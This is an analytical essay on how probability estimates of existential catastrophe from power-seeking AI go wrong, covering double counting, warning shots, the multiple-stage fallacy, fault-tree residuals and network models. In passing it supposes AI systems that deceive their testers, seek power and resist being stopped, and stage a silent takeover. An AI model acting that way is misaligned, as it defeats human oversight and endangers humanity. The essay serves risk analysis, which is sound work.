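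Double counting makes the total too high if the evidence is alarming and too low if it is comforting. Ignoring a common cause usually makes the total too low. Adding a standard amount to the product can't correct for these errors, because their direction depends on what the estimator did.

### Incentives and caution in Carlsmith's argument

Several considerations come up more than once in Carlsmith's report, most obviously incentives. They are the subject of premise 2, but they also affect premise 3, because a dangerous system looks more attractive when deploying it would bring a lot of money or military advantage. They affect premise 4 as well, because they tempt people to take the risk.

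Carlsmith seems to handle this correctly. He gave premise 3 a lower probability in the short version of the argument, which doesn't assume strong incentives, and he says the probability of premise 4 "goes up a lot" once he assumes premises 2 and 3.

Incentives to avoid harm are harder to track. Under premise 3, Carlsmith expects regulation, legal liability, public backlash and the threat of personal harm to make risky systems less attractive to deploy. Under premise 4, he expects market pressure, regulation and people's concern for themselves and others to help prevent failures on the scale of a trillion dollars. These reasons are nearly the same. But premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true, which means those pressures have not been enough to make the dangerous systems unattractive. An estimator should usually expect them to be weaker when judging premise 4.

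How much weaker depends on why premise 3 is true. If dangerous systems look attractive because they deceive their testers, regulators may be strict but unaware of the problem. If they look attractive because companies know the danger but want the profit, the pressures are probably weak, and relying on them again under premise 4 would be a mistake.

Carlsmith expects developers to vary widely in how cautious they are, and this variation could also be counted twice. Under premise 3, it is one reason somebody might find a dangerous system attractive enough to deploy. Under premise 4, he expects the less responsible developers to start using such systems and put pressure on the others to follow.

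Soares gives two examples of how bad this could get. In one, an AI system draws up plans to kill everyone, and its developers retrain it until it no longer seems to be doing so, then carry on. In the other, a team deploys a system it knows to be unsafe because a government has a copy and is already using it more recklessly. Carlsmith found the second easy to imagine. He thought the first would cause much more alarm, at least if the head of a leading AI company saw the plans, though he was less sure about subtler signs of bad intent.

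Much of this disagreement is about how competent the world is in general. That competence affects whether premises 3, 4 and 5 are true, so a reader who comes round to Soares's view should raise the probability of all three. But suppose the reader raises the probability of premise 3 because of the poor safety record of high-security laboratories. Their estimate for premise 4 should then already assume a fairly careless world. If they cite the laboratories again to raise premise 4 by the full amount, they make the same mistake as the estimator who got 54%.

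### How much depends on warning shots

Carlsmith's first reason for doubting premise 4 is that he expects many warning shots (smaller failures that alarm people) before any trillion-dollar failure, so the premise requires people to have responded badly to those warnings. He also doubts premise 5, partly because the world might "get its act together" after the damage reaches a trillion dollars.

Premise 5 assumes premise 4, so by that point people have probably seen several smaller failures and not done enough about them, which is evidence that they won't respond well to the next one either. But a trillion-dollar disaster is also a much stronger warning than anything before it. An estimator has to weigh these considerations against each other, and would be wrong to carry over the original hope about warning shots without adjusting it for premise 4.

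Soares and Carlsmith read the historical evidence differently. Soares calls the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning shot, and points out that governments still haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, despite its doubtful benefits. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but mentions the strong public reactions to the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone stops it, and thinks this could lead to research bans, and even to countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agrees that such an event might change people's minds, but expects that few AI systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone.

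A lack of warning shots is also ambiguous evidence. Carlsmith notes that a more capable system is better at predicting which attempts to gain power people will detect, so it may misbehave less often even if its objectives are no better. An estimator who treats the lack of warning shots as good news under each of premises 3, 4 and 5 could be counting the same weak evidence three times.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who reviewed the report and put the overall risk at 65%, objected that much of the optimism depends on warning shots or is correlated with them, and that there are many ways not to get suitable ones. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, proposed making warning shots a separate variable.

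Nanda's proposal could change Carlsmith's total, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people respond well to early failures. If they do, premise 4 is 40% likely and premise 5 is 20% likely. If they don't, the figures are 90% and 60%. The averages are 65% and 40%, which match Carlsmith's numbers and multiply to 26%. But the correct probability that both premises hold is 50% × 40% × 20% + 50% × 90% × 60% = 31%, which would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.1%.

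The calculation doesn't show that his total should be 6.1%, because he says his 40% already assumes premise 4. If he made that assumption fully, 26% is right. A separate variable would let readers check whether he did, because he would have to state how likely a good response is and how much it matters at each step.

The arrival date of APS systems is another common cause, and it also affects warning shots. A reader called Daniel, evidently Kokotajlo, argued in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that if these systems arrived by 2035, there would be few or no warning shots and little time for governments to react. He put the chance of catastrophe in that case at about 50%. Even a 10% chance of arrival by 2035 would then add a 5% risk from those years alone, which equals Carlsmith's total for the period to 2070.

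Carlsmith rejected the 50%. He expected some warning shots even with an early arrival, and did not think an early arrival meant that capabilities would then grow very quickly. The check is still useful because it makes an estimator describe one particular world and assess all the later premises within it.

Daniel also applied Carlsmith's style of reasoning to nuclear war. On this reasoning, countries probably won't build enough weapons to cause a nuclear winter. If they do, they will be afraid of accidents and build in safeguards. If a weapon goes off anyway, leaders will probably step back. Multiplying these doubts gives a low risk, but each of them relies on people being afraid of the same thing, and Daniel thought the real risk had been above 10%. Carlsmith replied that his own argument is less general. Part of his optimism comes from the possibility that alignment isn't very hard, which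 has no counterpart in the nuclear case.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares's broader complaint is that people who split a claim into steps, and want to seem reasonably uncertain about each one, tend to give answers near 50%. Six such answers multiply to about 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the claim is. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. Soares's example of this error, called the multiple-stage fallacy, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into a series of stages, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

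According to Soares, later probabilities should often become extreme. If the first few steps of an unlikely story come true, there is probably an underlying reason that makes the remaining steps likely too. For example, a candidate who survives several stages that experts expected to end his campaign is probably a better campaigner than they thought.

Carlsmith partly anticipated this. His report warns that people may fail to update on earlier premises, and may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise lowers the total. This reluctance matters even when the premises have no common cause. Someone who was certain of all six premises but capped each at 90% would end up with 53%.

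A commenter on Carlsmith's post *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives a more extreme version. Anyone can add conditions to an argument, such as that no rare physical process destroys the universe first. If we must, out of modesty, give each condition no more than 99%, ten of them lower the final probability by almost 10%. The commenter concludes that assigning a premise 100% probability should be no more controversial than leaving it out.

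Carlsmith's own numbers give only weak evidence that he made this mistake. If the number of steps had determined his answer, the three-premise version of his argument should have given a result several times higher than the six-premise version, but its result was slightly lower. The short version isn't an independent test, though, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep the two versions consistent.

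The positive version of the argument, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, did not reassure Soares, because in that version humanity survives if any one of the steps fails. Someone who is unsure about all six steps, and so gives each a probability close to 50%, is pushed towards a 63 in 64 chance of survival, just as they were pushed towards a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe.

Soares thought a better test was to write an argument in which survival requires several things at once. His example requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, so the same modest style of answering now implies that catastrophe is very likely.

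Carlsmith found the example helpful, but pointed out that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. Competent researchers might not be necessary, for example, if the problem is easy enough. So the 22.5% is a lower bound on survival, just as his 5% is a lower bound on catastrophe. Writing both arguments prevents an author from getting a comfortable answer just by choosing which outcome has to satisfy all the conditions, but it doesn't show which argument is closer to the truth.

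### Are some claims really made of many parts?

Carlsmith's main reply to Soares is that some claims do require many separate things to happen. He gives the example of someone who, next New Year's Day, gets hit by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after winning the lottery. The right way to estimate the chance of this is to multiply probabilities, and the answer should be tiny. He thinks the skill lies in finding how many separate parts a claim has and choosing premises that make the connections between them easy to see. If an underlying factor drives several premises, a good argument should make that factor a premise. For Trump's nomination, the forecaster should have asked how likely it was that he was a very effective campaigner, and left some probability that he would win even if he wasn't.

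By that standard, Carlsmith's six premises are not ideal. They leave out how competent governments and companies are and how quickly AI capabilities grow, although both affect several premises. He told Soares that he hoped to work on versions of the argument built around such factors.

He also suggested that some links between premises come from what people know rather than from anything in the world. For example, the difficulty of alignment doesn't seem to depend on how well governments respond to accidents, but both might turn out as badly as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, expects. Someone who learned that Yudkowsky had been right about the first few premises should trust him more about the rest, even if the premises have no common cause. An estimator who looks only for physical or political connections will miss this kind of link.

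Soares agreed that some arguments do have many necessary parts, and he accepted multiplying their probabilities. But he thought Carlsmith's numbers were far too low. He also thought that avoiding the problem takes considerable skill at making later probabilities extreme, and he didn't see that skill in the report.

An argument isn't wrong just because it has six steps, since the chain rule is a theorem, but the name "multiple-stage fallacy" can obscure this. People sometimes use the name to dismiss any estimate made by multiplying probabilities, without saying which probability is too low. Anyone who makes the charge should be able to point to a premise and explain what the estimator should have learned about it from the earlier ones. Merging steps can also mislead because, as Carlsmith notes, an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

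A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* said their first guess was that the fallacy explained why their own estimate differed so much from Carlsmith's. But they worried that it might be rude to call the conclusion of a careful analysis wrong without examining specific premises or providing an equally detailed analysis. Such a guess is a reason to look more closely at the premises, but it can't replace doing so.

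### When the product surprises its author

Garfinkel gave the six premises probabilities of 30%, 80%, 15%, 50%, 30% and 75%, which multiply to 0.4%. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said he was a little surprised the result was so small and would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He was sympathetic to the idea that having so many steps had biased his answer downwards, even if the argument does have many necessary parts.

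Closing this gap would not take enormous changes. If premise 3 rose from 15% to 30%, premise 4 from 50% to 75% and premise 5 from 30% to 50%, Garfinkel's total would be 2%. These three premises depend the most on developers' caution and the world's response to failures, so if he underestimated how strongly they are correlated, he would probably need to change several of them at once.

But his surprise doesn't show that the 0.4% was wrong. He may have formed his first impression of a couple of percent without thinking about everything that has to go wrong, in which case the multiplication corrected for that. His first impression may also have included catastrophes in which some premise is false. A gap between the two numbers is a reason to recheck the premises, which may lead an estimator to change either number.

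When Good Judgment later surveyed 21 superforecasters, it added a question asking them to compare the product of their answers with the probability they would have given directly to an existential catastrophe in which all six premises are true. If the two differed significantly, they had to say in which direction. An advantage of this wording is that both numbers cover the same catastrophes, so a difference between them can't come from pathways that the premises leave out. But Good Judgment first told the forecasters that the many-premise structure might bias people towards low numbers, which suggested an answer to them.

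The group's overall estimate of 1% is higher than the 0.2% you get by multiplying its median answers, but a gap between medians is only weak evidence of bias.

The answers to individual premises give a better idea of where a problem could be. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, but gave premise 4 only 25% and premise 5 only 5%, compared with his 65% and 40%. If they gave both low numbers because they were confident that people would respond to early failures, some may have relied on that confidence twice. But 5% could also be consistent if they thought AI systems might do a few trillion dollars of damage and still be nowhere near able to disempower humanity.

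## Ways to close the gaps and remove the overlaps

A good repair to a premise chain would include the pathways it leaves out, prevent double counting and require only probabilities that people can estimate. These aims conflict because premises that cover more cases are usually vaguer, and a model that tracks more connections needs more estimates.

### A branch for everything else

The simplest repair is to keep the six premises and add one estimate for existential catastrophe from all other causes, so that no pathway is left out. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two works this way, though only for power-seeking. The number is hard to choose because people tend to underestimate the probability of unlisted causes.

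The classic evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, and the one in this study covered the reasons a car might not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. One group of students saw six named categories, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for all other problems. Two more groups saw trees with three of the six missing. Everyone divided 100 starting failures among the categories shown, and the instructions warned that the named ones probably didn't cover every possibility. The researchers also ran the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

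| Who answered | Missing categories | Number of people | Share given to "all other" | Consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

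If the students who saw a shortened tree had been consistent, they would have given "all other" as much probability as people with the full tree gave to "all other" and the missing categories combined. Instead, they moved only 16% of the missing probability to "all other" in one version and 28% in the other, and spread the rest over the categories they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start.

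Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability, but there were so few of them that the difference between them and the students could be chance. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. So AI researchers may estimate a residual better than students would, but they would probably still set it too low.

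Psychologists disagree about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure what belongs under "all other" (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). If trust is the problem, a careful and respected report could make its readers worse at noticing what it leaves out.

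*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes another explanation, that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. In the full tree, equal shares would give 57% to "all other" and the three categories that one group didn't see, since together they are four of the seven categories. In the shortened tree, "all other" is one of four and would get 25%. The students' answers fell from 47% to 14% in one version and from 61% to 23% in the other, which is roughly the drop we would expect if this explanation is right. A recent replication of related work, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but finds that it depends on context more than expected.

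If this explanation is right, estimates based on the full tree aren't necessarily accurate either. The researchers compared one group's answers with another's, not with repair records. They also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. So naming ten extra AI pathways may stop readers from ignoring them but also lead readers to overestimate the total.

The way the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers divided its scenarios may have influenced the answers. Three of its six scenarios were about misaligned AI, and the median answer for those three together was 50%, exactly an equal share. This could be a coincidence, since many individual answers were very uneven. Someone making an estimate can check for this effect by dividing the causes in two different ways and seeing whether the total changes.

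The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of a nuclear core melt. A review committee later wrote that it was certain the study's error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much. It blamed inadequate data and poor statistics, among other things. Estimates of AI catastrophe rest on even less data, so giving a wide range for the residual is more honest than giving a single figure.

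Slovic and colleagues note that experts also overlook how people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but people then build more on the flood plain, so the average yearly loss can rise. An estimator could make the same mistake about AI by assuming that better alignment won't lead people to hand it more decisions.

Engineers also have to account for common causes of failure. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. Conventional fault trees assume that failures are independent, and *Next Generation Fault Tree Analysis Methods* says modern systems commonly violate this assumption. One standard correction assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures also disables its backup. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared,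 both fail about once in 1,000 times, instead of once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Engineers can estimate the shared fraction from maintenance records, but there are no comparable records for AI takeovers.

Adding a branch to Carlsmith's argument doesn't correct any double counting among the six premises. It can also add more if the estimator counts a mixed case, such as a coup in which the AI betrays the plotters, under both the premises and the branch. Sorting futures by their first failed premise prevents that added double counting. It also replaces "everything else" with six described worlds, which are easier to think about, though estimating six separate probabilities might itself raise the total.

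### Broader definitions

Carlsmith could also cover more cases by following his own suggestion to speak simply of catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source. Premise 4 might then be that AI systems cause more than $1 trillion of damage, and premise 5 that the damage grows into a permanent loss of humanity's potential. If he also dropped the requirement that the systems be APS systems, the premises would cover a false missile warning and a ruinous war between obedient military agents.

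However, this removes the reason to expect one premise to lead to the next. Power-seeking systems would work against anyone trying to stop them, so a trillion dollars of damage could be an early stage of something much worse, whereas a trillion-dollar software failure has no similar tendency to grow.

Suppose power-seeking causes the damage in a quarter of the futures where AI does a trillion dollars' worth, and 40% of those futures end in existential catastrophe. In the other three quarters, the damage comes from accidents, crashes and wars, and 1% of those futures end in existential catastrophe. The broader premise 5 should then have a probability of about 11%. An estimator would find it very hard to reach that figure by thinking about "catastrophic behaviour" in general. They still have to separate power-seeking from the other causes, which the broader definition seemed to make unnecessary.

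Smaller changes to the premises work better. Replacing "superficially attractive to deploy" with "likely to gain real-world influence" would cover more cases where a system escapes from testing. Leaving out the incentives premise, as the three-premise version does, covers cases where researchers build a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith's explanation still applies after either change, because the systems are still seeking power.

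*A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, and participants in a workshop on the model suggested further changes. They thought the $1 trillion threshold fitted some takeovers badly, such as a silent coup through manipulation and economic pressure, and some asked whether spending on defence should count towards it. Several also wanted to split premise 3 into the likelihood that people build misaligned APS systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. The split would cover the case of a careless developer who skips a small amount of extra safety work.

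These changes do little to reduce double counting. Developers' caution still affects several premises, however broadly an author words them. A very broad premise may make the problem worse, because almost any alarming news about AI seems relevant to it.

### Two premises and four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use far fewer premises in *AI Survival Stories*. According to Svarc's commentary on the paper, *Defending Alignment*, the premises are that AI systems will improve until they become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to control their own destiny. The argument covers the next few thousand years, so it also avoids most of the difficulty with Carlsmith's 2070 deadline.

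Humanity survives only if one of the premises is false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways that could happen, which they call survival stories. The first premise is false if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or if people ban AI research. The second is false if AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy it.

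Svarc's argument covers much more than Carlsmith's six premises. It requires only that AI be causally responsible in some non-trivial way, so a gradual loss of human influence can count even if no system seeks power. But its first premise requires extremely powerful systems. Humanity could be destroyed while that premise is false, for example if terrorists design a pathogen with a narrow AI tool or a simple classifier triggers a nuclear war. Anyone estimating the total risk from AI still needs to add a residual for these cases.

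Having two premises leaves fewer places to use evidence twice, but it can still happen across the four survival stories. If a ban fails because countries are afraid of falling behind, the same fear may lead them to rush alignment research and neglect oversight. It is therefore doubtful that the challenges to each story are "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others, as Cappelen and colleagues say, according to Svarc. An estimator should be less hopeful about the later stories after assuming that the ban has failed.

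The number of stories matters too. Someone who gives each of the four a 50% chance of coming true if the earlier ones fail gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. Adding a fifth story with the same chance, such as AI systems fighting one another until people regain control, would halve this to about 3%. If each of the four has a 90% chance, the risk is one in 10,000. So the format can produce a reassuring answer in the same way that a long list of premises can.

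Most of the hard questions fall under the second premise. Svarc discusses only the alignment story, and he still has to answer four arguments against it. One is that AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's. He replies that nation-states also have long-term goals that conflict with some people's, and that such conflict alone is not a strong reason to expect nation-states to destroy humanity. A convincing argument would need to describe how the conflict leads to destruction.

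Another argument is that power helps with almost any goal. Svarc replies that this doesn't establish how much power a system would seek, or what it would give up to get it. A father needs some power to care for his children, but more power isn't always better for him. To support their second premise this way, Cappelen and colleagues would need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, seeking power is a system's best option even if doing so destroys humanity.

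Svarc also criticises their evidence that training gives AI systems the wrong goals. Some of it comes from a paper whose researchers designed many of their examples to go wrong, and who warned that readers can infer little from the examples about how often this happens in practice.

These replies weaken the case for the second premise, though they don't show that alignment will succeed. They also show that an argument with only two premises can hide why readers doubt it. In Carlsmith's version, a reader who agrees that conflict needn't lead to destruction could lower the probability of premise 5 and leave premise 4 alone, while a reader who doubts that systems would seek much power could lower the probability of premise 4. With two premises, both readers would lower the probability of the second.

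### Common causes as variables

A network model is the most direct way to avoid double counting. Each uncertain fact is a variable, arrows show which variables influence which, and the modeller sets the probabilities of each variable for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. Developers' caution, for instance, could be a variable with arrows to premises 3, 4 and 5. A survey showing that most companies skip safety tests would then change the estimate of caution once, and the model would recalculate the probability of each premise.

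A network can also have several branches that end in catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends analysing pathways separately because multiplying the same factors for every pathway would hide important differences between them. It also warns that the pathways may share vulnerabilities, and a network can represent those shared vulnerabilities.

The 2023 model looks like this kind of network, with about 150 objects, including variables joined by arrows. But its central calculation still multiplies the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises, which users can enter themselves. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* says that these inputs are probably correlated "for numerous reasons", but the model treats them as independent and has no variables for common causes.

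This affects what happens when the model combines several people's estimates. For two uncertain estimates x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E means the average and cov is the covariance, which is positive if people who give a high x also tend to give a high y. Suppose one reviewer gives two premises 80% each and another gives them 20% each. Multiplying the average for each premise gives 25%, but the reviewers' own totals average 34%. The missing nine points are the covariance, and a model that assumes independence leaves them out.

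The model's numbers come from Carlsmith, the people who reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy, and the model's users. It turns the differences between reviewers into a probability distribution for each premise. Users can also enter two estimates based on broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe or technological change were right, and choose how much weight to give them. Workshop participants recommended giving them as much weight as Carlsmith's premises. Adding these estimates is a reasonable way to allow for errors in his argument, but it doesn't identify any pathway the argument leaves out. The participants noted that the model leaves out catastrophes that don't involve a power-seeking system.

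More detail can also make the output harder to interpret. In the model, adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's original estimates lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the average. If an author instead lists six things humanity must get right, adding uncertainty seems to make catastrophe more likely. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains that both effects are illusions and that the average is the right figure to use.

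A network with real common causes would need many more inputs. Suppose a modeller adds two independent yes-or-no variables, whether developers are careful and whether AI capabilities grow quickly. These variables have four combinations, so each of the six premises could need four probabilities instead of one. Those 24 probabilities, plus one for each new variable, make 26 inputs. To include the residual, the modeller also needs the chance of catastrophe in each of the six groups with a failed premise, for all four combinations. That adds another 24 inputs, for a total of 50.

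Many of these 50 numbers would be guesses about very specific worlds. Some would be easier to estimate than Carlsmith's originals, because imagining how a careless developer would respond to an accident is simpler than averaging over every kind of developer. The modeller can also leave out arrows that have little effect. But nobody has data for most of the inputs, and an error in the estimate of developers' caution would now affect several premises.

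AMTAIR is a project to automate part of this work by extracting formal models from written arguments about AI safety. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, which describes the project, says that Carlsmith spent months developing his model by hand. Automation could make it much easier to compare arguments and spot shared assumptions. It would not help with pathways that nobody has written about, since a model extracted from Carlsmith's report would have the same gaps as the report.

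### The shared resource again

The ten fishing agents that emptied a lake while faithfully serving their owners are a good test of all four repairs. Suppose the agents instead serve rival countries and use up a resource that humanity can't survive without. Carlsmith's premises leave this catastrophe out because all the agents are aligned APS systems.

| Repair | Where the catastrophe goes | What the estimator has to judge |
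|---|---|---|
| Extra branch | "All other causes" | How likely all the unnamed catastrophes are together |
| Broader definitions | Premises about catastrophic behaviour | Why agents that each do their job well would cause a disaster together |
| Two premises | The second premise, if the agents are extremely powerful | Whether any of the survival stories would prevent it |
| Network | A separate branch, if the modeller adds one | Whether rival owners can agree on limits and enforce them |

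The extra branch covers the catastrophe even if nobody has thought of it, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that an estimator who hasn't thought of it will probably set that branch's probability too low. Broader definitions include the catastrophe by name, but they could point to the wrong remedy. A premise about how hard it is to build systems that don't behave catastrophically suggests improving each agent, and better agents might deplete the resource faster.

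The two-premise argument covers the catastrophe, but two of its survival stories don't fit it well. Oversight means detecting and disabling systems that have the goal of destroying humanity, and none of these agents has that goal. In the alignment story, AI systems won't destroy humanity because doing so doesn't promote their goals. But these agents use up the resource because none of them can save it alone, even though losing it doesn't promote any agent's goals in the long run. So someone who judged alignment only by what each agent wants would be too optimistic.

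A network can represent the actual cause. Chin recommends mapping the interactions between agents to manage this type of risk, and the map could include a variable for whether the owners can make an enforceable agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance they can, and that the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% if they can and 2% if they can't. The average chance of catastrophe is then 1.1%. Across the 38.5% of futures where premise 3 or 4 is the first to fail, this pathway would add about 0.4 percentage points to the total risk.

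The same variable would also affect premise 5, because countries that can enforce limits on a shared resource are more likely to respond together when a misaligned system starts to take over. If a major treaty collapsed, the estimator could lower the chance of an agreement once, and both risks would rise in the model. The 2% is still a guess, but people who disagree with it can argue about whether rival countries keep their agreements, and there is some historical evidence on that.
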